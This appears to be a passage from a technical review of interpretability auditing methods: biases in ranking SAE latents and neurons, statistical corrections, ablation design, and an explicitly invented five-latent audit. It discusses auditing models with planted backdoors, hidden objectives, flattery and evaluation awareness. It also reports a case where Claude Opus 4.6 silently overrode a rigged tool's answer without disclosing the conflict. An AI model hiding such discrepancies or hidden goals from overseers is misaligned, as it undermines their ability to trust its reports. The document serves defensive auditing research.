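In their November 2026 work, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what they add to the model's output as well as by what makes them fire. To find what further training had changed, they compared each neuron in the trained model with the same neuron in the original. They applied this to models with backdoors (behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) and to models whose narrow training had caused broader misbehaviour. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Some of the methods worked directly from the model's weights, so the auditor didn't have to guess a prompt that sets off the behaviour, which avoids one weakness of AuditBench's SAE tool.

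*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John, so an auditor who searched such descriptions for "John" without checking what the neurons output would miss it.

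This neuron also acts through negative activations, which add the reverse of its usual output. A list that started with the highest positive values would lead the auditor to the wrong passages. Sorting by absolute value would avoid that error, but the description would still not mention John.

Some biases remain even with better selection. Shone and Dunlap's methods use automated descriptions, the most strongly activating passages and readouts from the J-lens, so a neuron can be overlooked if all three misrepresent it. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If a hidden behaviour is spread across many neurons in the same way, each may change only slightly, and a list of the largest individual changes could omit most of them. No one has shown that either problem caused a wrong verdict.

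In some settings, activation size is a better guide to importance than the examples of misleading scores might suggest. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations in each run raised the model's language-modelling loss by only 2.9%. Stronger activations generally had more influence and were easier to describe accurately.

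The result supports ignoring most weak activations when studying a model's ordinary performance. It gives less support to relying on a short list, because the test kept 7.8% of the activations. If 100,000 neurons were available at a token, 7,800 would remain, and an auditor reading the top 50 would see fewer than 1% of those. Average loss is also insensitive to rare behaviour. Suppose all passages started with the same loss, and removing weak activations doubled it on one passage in 1,000 and left the others unchanged. The average would rise by 0.1%, even if that passage contained the behaviour the auditor was looking for.

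### Replacing the list with a written explanation

The *natural language autoencoders* of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't give the auditor a ranked list of latents at all. One language model turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and a second model tries to recover the activation from the text. Training reduces the average error

$$E\big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big],$$

where $R(z)$ is the recovered activation. All activations are first scaled to length 1, so a token doesn't count more merely because its activation is longer.

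Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave these explanations to automated auditors investigating the model with a hidden objective from Marks and colleagues. These auditors found the root cause of the model's misalignment more effectively than auditors using the baseline methods. They could do so without seeing the training data that caused it, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues contrast with earlier work. This is good evidence that the explanations help, but it comes from a single deliberately misaligned model, and AuditBench shows how much results can vary with the target.

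A short text that replaces the list still has to leave things out, and training rewards the details that help most with reconstruction. Suppose that a concept accounts for 0.5% of the variance in the activations but controls whether the model deceives the user. Leaving it out lowers the explained variance by only half a percentage point, and the explanations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated already left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. The training objective therefore gives the concept little weight, much as an SAE's does. This argument is based on the objective, so it doesn't establish how often real explanations leave out such concepts.

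Written explanations also contain false statements about the text the model has read. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims stayed about equally common throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several tokens. They could check only claims about the text, because a claim such as that the model is planning to deceive someone has no original document to compare it with.

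Searching many tokens for one suspicious explanation creates another risk. To measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any one explanation indicated awareness of a test. If each explanation had an independent false-alarm rate $f$, the chance of wrongly counting a transcript would be

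$$1-(1-f)^{50}.$$

A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce false alarms in 39% of transcripts, and a rate of 3% would produce them in 78%. The automated grader agreed with human grading on 97% of 186 explanations, but if the other 3% were random false alarms, the rule would be useless.

The rule did much better than that on transcripts of ordinary use. It counted only two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code, its programming assistant, as showing awareness of a test, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be somewhat higher, perhaps up to 14%, but the sample does rule out the 39% and 78% in the calculation. The two errors are understandable because a model can represent the topic of evaluation without believing that it is being evaluated.

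In the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanation at that token referred to deception, so an auditor who searched the transcript for that word could easily have wrongly reported that the model planned to mislead the user.

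Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that the references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Other explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 itself before calling the tool. A separate analysis based on gradients and SAE latents supported this, as the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy as it answered and hadn't planned to deceive.

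## How can an audit tool detect and correct these biases?

No single importance score avoids all of these biases, so an auditor has to combine several checks. Most of these checks need far less compute than training a model, but some faults pass every check.

### Settle the question and the units

The auditor should start by writing down the target quantity, which is defined by the behaviour to explain, the prompts to average over and the change to make inside the model. For example, it could be the average fall in the log-odds that a model endorses a user's false claim when one latent is set to the value it has on a matching prompt with a true claim. Writing this down first makes it harder to switch later to whichever score gives the most interesting list of features.

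The definition should also include the size of the intervention. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) tested smaller versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The test swapped internal values between images and checked whether the small and full networks still gave the same answer. The best small network agreed with the full one 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, argues that researchers should also disclose the assumptions behind their scores. For instance, researchers who report a patching result usually assume that the patch didn't activate a normally dormant parallel circuit.

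Next, the auditor should put all scores in the same units, ideally each latent's effect on the output. To avoid overlooking rare latents, the auditor can keep a second list, sorted by average effect on the prompts where each latent is active. This list is noisier, since a latent active on five prompts has only five measurements.

### How high would a useless latent score?

The auditor can estimate how high a latent can score by chance by shuffling the behaviour labels among the prompts and recalculating every score. The activations stay the same, so this requires no further model runs. However, comparing each latent only with its own shuffled scores is impractical for a large dictionary. The smallest p-value that $K$ shuffles can give is $1/(K+1)$, so meeting Bonferroni's threshold for 32,768 latents at the 5% level would take 655,359 shuffles.

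A *max-statistic* test needs only about a thousand shuffles. After each shuffle, the auditor records the highest score of any latent, and a real score has to beat 95% of these maxima. The test accounts for correlations between latents because shuffling preserves them. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) applies this test to a search of 1,089 locations in a language model for the best representation of demographic identity.

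Significance tests should not treat related prompts as independent. In its patching experiments, *Readable, Faithful, Used* asked 20 questions for each of 12 pairs of personas. It calculated significance from the 12 pairs rather than the 240 answers, because answers from the same pair are all affected by that pair's peculiarities. Similarly, an auditor with 50 prompts, each phrased four ways, should shuffle labels across the 50 prompts while keeping each prompt's four phrasings together.

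To test whether a latent affects the model, which shuffled labels can't show, an auditor can compare it with other latents that are equally active. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports such a comparison for SAEs on two Pythia models. It labels each latent with the next token it is most associated with, removes the latent, and checks whether predictions of that token suffer more than other predictions. They did for 45% of 405 strongly associated latents, compared with 0.5% of matched latents, which were about as active but had different labels. Removing just any active latent therefore doesn't produce the effect.

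The other 55% are harder to interpret, because the test may have missed real effects. To check this, the researchers removed directions they had built to influence the token's prediction. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions. In the larger one, removing them often had the wrong relative effect, so failing the test there is only weak evidence against a latent.

### Choose on one set of prompts, confirm on another

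The top score among thousands of latents is usually partly due to luck, so it tends to fall on new prompts. An auditor can correct for this by selecting latents on one set of prompts and reporting their scores on another. For example, *Glyph* (2026), which links SAE latents to medical outcomes in clinical data, selects links at one site with a Bonferroni threshold equivalent to about 600,000 tests. It then retests these links on three held-out groups of patients, without retraining the SAE, and checks that each link is still significant and in the same direction.

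The confirmation stage involves fewer tests, so it can use a milder correction. The usual choice is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q,$$

and reports the first $i$ latents, where $q$ is the target rate. Suppose 20 latents reach this stage, $q$ is 10%, and the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.03. The first five limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. If no later p-value meets its limit, the auditor reports four latents, whereas Bonferroni's correction would allow only two. Latents that pass an ordinary 5% test but miss the corrected limit can go on a separate list of leads, much as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) separates confirmatory from exploratory results.

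A 10% target holds on average over many audits, so any one list may contain a higher share of false findings. A finding also counts as true if the latent is associated with the label for any reason. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports an example from a search for latents that distinguish GPT-2 small's failures on the name-completion task. The model failed on 61 of 300 prompts, and 146 of 24,576 latents passed a strict correction for multiple tests. The latent most strongly associated with failure was described as "cryptographic keys", but it was responding to the phrase "the keys", which occurred in 45 prompts. GPT-2 small failed on 93% of those prompts and 7.5% of the rest.

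The association was real and would recur on new prompts from the same template. But removing the latent didn't help. Accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi left those prompts out, only five latents passed, although the test was also weaker with just 19 failures remaining. They repeated the whole analysis with five random seeds, and the "keys" latent came first in only one. The latents that came first in the other four were all in the top five of the original run, so changing the seed mostly reordered latents that were nearly tied.

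Confirmation prompts should therefore come from a different template, and ideally from a different writer. This takes human time. Splitting a fixed set of prompts also leaves fewer for selection, and halving that number makes chance correlations about 40% larger.

### Do knockoffs work on SAE latents?

Knockoffs are synthetic decoys for input variables, meant to select variables and control false discoveries in one step. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied them to SAE latents from Pythia-70M, using the positive or negative sentiment of film reviews as the label. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents, out of 32,768, with the highest average activation over 4,096 sentences, and drew their knockoffs from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the latents. Enkhbayar then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to all 1,024 latents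 and knockoffs. Each latent's statistic was the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 latents.

Enkhbayar notes in the abstract that the guarantee rests on a normal stand-in for the latents' distribution, despite claiming elsewhere that it requires no assumption of normality. Real SAE latents are far from normally distributed. For example, the latent with the third-highest statistic was active on 5.2% of sentences and exactly zero on the rest, while a normal knockoff is almost never exactly zero. An analyst could therefore tell the two apart by counting zeros, but the theory requires that swapping a latent with its knockoff be undetectable.

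This mismatch can create false discoveries. Suppose an irrelevant latent switches on only when a relevant one is very active. Its knockoff copies the linear part of the relationship but not the switch. If sentiment depends nonlinearly on the relevant latent, the irrelevant latent can help the regression more than its knockoff does. The published results don't show how often this happened. A researcher could measure the frequency by generating labels from a few known latents, running the procedure and counting the false selections.

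The filter for average activation brings back the bias towards large and frequent activations. Two of the ten latents with the highest statistics were active on only 5% and 7% of sentences, so rare latents can be informative. One of them had an average activation of 0.098 across all sentences and about 1.5 when active. A latent that is active on 1% of sentences would need an activation of 9.8 to reach the same average. The filter also changes what the procedure tests, because each latent is tested given only the other 511 that remain. A latent can therefore pass as a proxy for one that the filter removed.

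Enkhbayar's regression also has a scale problem. The published algorithm centres the latents but doesn't give them equal variance, so the L1 penalty falls more heavily on latents with small activations, as it did on fares measured in kilometres. This wouldn't break the guarantee, because valid knockoffs would have the same scale as their originals, but it affects which latents the method can find.

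Some of Enkhbayar's conclusions go beyond the results. Enkhbayar infers that 75% of the 512 latents carry no signal, but a relevant latent can also miss the threshold. With valid knockoffs, an irrelevant latent is as likely to have a negative statistic as a positive one. Only 180 statistics were zero or negative, which suggests that at most about 360 latents, or 70%, were irrelevant. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative statistics as a sign of misleading latents, but some of these occur by chance. The results come from one random seed, and the reported accuracy of 77.4% is for the training sentences.

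The choice of label matters more for an audit than any of this. The sentiment labels came from a public data set, and the calculation never used Pythia's own output, so a selected latent carries information about sentiment that the model may not use. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association with the task doesn't imply causal importance.

A successor, Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, tests ablation effects instead. It runs the model with and without each latent on a sequence of prompts and accumulates the evidence in an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the latent has no effect. An e-value is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against "no effect" at fair odds. If the latent has no effect, the chance of the e-value reaching 20 is at most 5%. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains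 that e-values suit researchers who check results as they arrive, and that they can be combined even when the tests depend on each other.

To control the false discovery rate at $\alpha$ among $K$ latents, the researcher ranks the latents from largest to smallest e-value and reports the top $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$th e-value is at least $K/(\alpha k)$. Khera tested 89 latents of GPT-2 small on name completion with a 5% target and found six, which each needed an e-value of at least about 297. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task.

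Normal knockoffs found no latents in the same data, but this is weak evidence against them because, at a 5% target, the usual knockoff rule has to report at least 20 latents or none, so it couldn't have returned a list of six. Khera's test looks for latents that are individually necessary, so it will miss any that have a backup.

Betting methods can also save computation. Asiaee used one to show that restoring a circuit of 13 attention heads recovers at least 90% of GPT-2's name-completion behaviour on average. This took 102 samples, compared with 1,875 for a simpler statistical bound.

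### Measure effects in groups and at several strengths

Even a well-confirmed association doesn't determine what an intervention will do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves this with an argument that also applies to the three thermometer models, which agreed on all real data but reacted differently when only one reading changed. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that ranked first by association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

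Guo and colleagues chose that example after seeing the results, but the pattern held across four models. Gradients predicted the direction of a latent's ablation effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and linear probes did so in 17% to 35%. Part of the gap arises because the probes read only the last token. They often predicted no effect for latents active elsewhere, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong.

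An auditor can use gradients to shortlist latents, then ablate only those. In Guo and colleagues' steering tests, gradients predicted the effects of changes well up to the size of a latent's maximum observed activation. At five times that size, most predictions were off by more than half.

Ablating latents one at a time misses concepts that the SAE splits across several latents. The auditor can instead group latents whose activations are strongly correlated and ablate each group together. For 1,000 latents in 50 groups, this takes 50 ablations per prompt, while testing every pair would take 499,500. As with single-latent ablation, the edit should leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place.

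*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) tests groups of latents that help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. Removing these groups lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points compared with removing random groups of the same size and similar activity. Random groups are a better baseline than no ablation because removing more latents usually does more damage.

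Removing components as a group can still miss important ones. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), GPT-2 was still correct on 98% of prompts after 15 name-related latents were removed, presumably because the model had other routes to the answer. *Many Are My Names* (2026) avoids this problem by steering, which adds a latent's direction to the activations instead of removing the latent. Steering can show that a latent can produce a behaviour even when other latents also contribute to it, but not that the model normally uses that latent. The added signal may also be unnaturally strong.

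For each latent in a group, the auditor should report a marginal and a conditional score. To compute the marginal score, the auditor replaces the latent's value with its value on a random prompt. For the conditional score, the replacement value comes from a prompt on which the other latents in the group have similar values. A high marginal score and a low conditional score suggest that the other latents carry the same information. Conditional scores require enough similar prompts, which may not exist for rare latents.

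Changing the type of ablation can reverse a finding. The forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* reports that setting one attention head's output to zero in Gemma-2-2B cut a latent's activity by 57%, while replacing the output with its average raised the activity by 7%. An account of a single head driving the latent was already half-written before the second method was tried.

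*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares three interventions on a circuit for flattery and lying in six models. Of the 18 results, 14 were significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In Llama-3.3-70B, two of the interventions had very clear effects, but mean ablation had no significant effect, which the paper links to a low starting rate of the behaviour. Trying three types of ablation at three strengths takes nine times as many runs, so an auditor would probably do this only for shortlisted groups.

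### Score components jointly

Grouping by correlation won't find components that work together without being active together. Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka Attribution addresses this by training all the scores at once to preserve the model's behaviour. At each step it picks a random number $k$ and gives component $j$ a mask between 0 and 1,

$$\alpha_j = \sigma(s_j + c_k), \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = k,$$

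where $s_j$ is the component's score and $c_k$ is whatever constant makes the masks add up to $k$. The smaller a component's mask, the more of its activation comes from a second prompt. Because $k$ varies during training, a single ranking supplies a circuit of any size. Arora and colleagues also applied the method to SAE latents and gave the reconstruction error a score of its own. An auditor could use that score to judge how much of a behaviour the SAE misses.

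The method's average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes was 5.6 on a standard benchmark, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A perfect circuit scores 1, so an average of 5.6 means many circuits greatly exaggerated the model's preference for the right answer. Arora and colleagues recognise the problem and propose a second measure that gives small circuits more weight and is based on how often a circuit still prefers the right answer. On that measure, their standard method was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component.

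Joint training suits a function such as $\min(a, b)$, where neither component achieves anything alone. It may do worse when components back each other up. In $\max(a, b)$, for example, keeping one component is enough to preserve the behaviour, so the other can rank low in importance.

*MinShap* (2026) is a method designed for redundant features. It starts from the contribution of latent $j$ given a set $S$ of other latents,

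$$VI_j^S = E\big[f_{S\cup\{j\}}(X) - f_S(X)\big],$$

where $f_S$ is the output with every latent outside $S$ set to zero. With 20 latents, each has 524,288 possible sets of companions. The method relies on the assumption that a latent which adds nothing to a small set adds nothing to a larger one. The function $\min(a, b)$ violates this assumption.

### Compare the model with a panel of others

An auditor can also shorten the list by removing whatever is normal for models of the same kind. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one dictionary, the *atlas*, on the activations of several models at once. For a new model with activations $h_\star$, they fit only a linear decoder $D_\star$ that predicts those activations from the atlas latents $z_A$. They then train a separate SAE on the remainder,

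$$r_\star = h_\star - D_\star z_A.$$

The atlas's latents represent what the panel does not account for. Training and labelling the atlas takes a lot of resources, but auditors can reuse it for each new model.

Wu and Che used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and held out either Mistral or Qwen as the model to audit. They planted three behaviours in each audited model, including the promotion of a fictional dessert brand. A latent for the planted behaviour ranked first in all six runs. By comparison, the best relevant latent on Mistral ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder. Suppressing the top six directions lowered the rate of planted behaviour from 100% to zero without affecting responses to the control prompts.

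These results are weaker evidence for the atlas than the ranks suggest. Wu and Che ranked latents by comparing transcripts that showed the planted behaviour with transcripts that didn't, so an auditor would already have to know which prompts bring it out. An auditor who reads the top 50 would also see the latents ranked 9th and 12th.

The remainder also contains a lot of ordinary material. The atlas left 59% of the variance unexplained in Mistral and 73% in Qwen, but also 31% to 53% in the models it was trained on. Anything the whole panel shares will look normal, so if every model in the panel had learned to flatter users, flattery would not stand out. The choice of panel also affects what looks strange. Qwen's remainder contained latents for framing political topics in terms of law and order, and Wu and Che note that a panel with more closely related models might have accounted for them.

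### Test the procedure where the answer is known

An auditor can test the whole procedure on models with planted behaviours, measuring how often it ranks the relevant latents high enough for the auditor to read them. To measure false alarms, the auditor also needs models that had a similar amount of harmless further training. Training both sets of models may be the most expensive step, and good results on them may not carry over to behaviours that arose by accident.

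Testing against known features also helps explain scores of zero. In a poorly trained SAE on a toy model, Bal found that 17 of 22 latents matched to known features had an ablation score of exactly zero, because they never activated when the feature was present. An audit tool could distinguish these from latents that were active but had no effect by logging how often each latent was active.

No standard protocol combines all these steps. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons among the things statisticians could still develop.

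### An invented audit of five latents

The following audit and its numbers are invented. An auditor uses an SAE with 32,768 latents to find out why a model endorses users' false claims. Latent A responds to surprising statements, B to the phrase "as an expert", C to praise, D to agreement, and E to the start of a reply. The auditor puts all five through every step, even if they fail one. The last three rows give the fall in the log-odds of endorsing a false claim.

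| Step | A | B | C | D | E | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 12 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | A, B, E, C, D |
| Size of write | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | E, B, A, C, D |
| Correlation with endorsement, 400 prompts | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.26 | B, C, D, E, A |
| Correlation on 400 new prompts | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.25 | D, C, E, B, A |
| Correlation given the other four latents | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.27 | E, D, C, B, A |
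| Zero ablation, one at a time | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 1.2 | E, C, D, A, B |
| Zero ablation, C and D together | 0.3 | 0 | 1.6 (with D) | 1.6 (with C) | 1.2 | C+D, E, A, B |
| Value from a matching true claim, C and D together | 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 (with D) | 1.4 (with C) | 0.03 | C+D, A, E, B |

Feature A ranks first initially because its activations are large, but its decoder direction has a length of only 0.2. Shuffling the labels on the first 400 prompts gives a max-statistic threshold of 0.24. A fails this threshold, and the other four features pass. B then fails on the new prompts. One writer had used "as an expert" mostly in prompts that the model went on to endorse, and someone else wrote the new prompts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with a false discovery target of 10%, keeps C, D and E.

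C and D have a correlation of 0.9, so each adds little once the other is known. An auditor who looked only at conditional scores would pursue E. Zero ablation also favours E, but E's activation always stays between 3.8 and 4.2, far from zero. When E's activation is instead replaced with its value from a matching prompt, the effect almost disappears.

Removing C and D together has about twice the summed effect of removing each alone, which suggests that each can partly replace the other. The auditor repeats the joint removal on 99 random pairs of latents with similar activity. None lowers the log-odds by more than 0.2, so the p-value for C and D is 1/100. The auditor reports C and D as one finding and leaves open whether other latents contribute.

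The table below matches each bias to a symptom that an auditor might notice, a check and a correction.

| Bias | Symptom | Check | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-valued variables in trees | An ID number ranks high | Shuffle the outcomes and retrain | Score on examples the tree hasn't seen |
| Search over many latents | The top latents change with new prompts | Compare with the highest scores under shuffled labels | Confirm on new prompts and control the false discovery rate |
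| Confounded prompts | The top latent responds to one word or template | Split the results by wording | Write prompts from a different template |
| Correlated inputs | Marginal and conditional scores disagree | Shuffle or remove the correlated inputs together | Report both scores and the group's score |
| Backups and split concepts | Small effects separately, a large effect together | Ablate groups and reduce activations partially | Report the group as one finding |
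| Unnatural replacement values | Zero ablation and patching disagree | Vary the type and strength of ablation | Use values from matching prompts |
| Absorption and hedging | A latent is silent on obvious cases or active on unrelated ones | Test it on examples chosen by concept | Compare several dictionaries and a supervised probe |
| False novelties in crosscoders | Many latents seem unique to one model | Refit each latent's strength in both models | Use BatchTopK and filter by the refitted strengths |
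| Arbitrary units | Rescaling a latent changes its rank | Multiply activation by decoder length | Rank by effect on the output |
| Saturated or cancelling gradients | A low gradient score but a large ablation effect | Patch random groups of low-ranked components | Use integrated gradients or patch directly |
| Preference for frequent latents | A large effect on few prompts, a low average | Sort by effect when active | Keep a separate list of rare latents |
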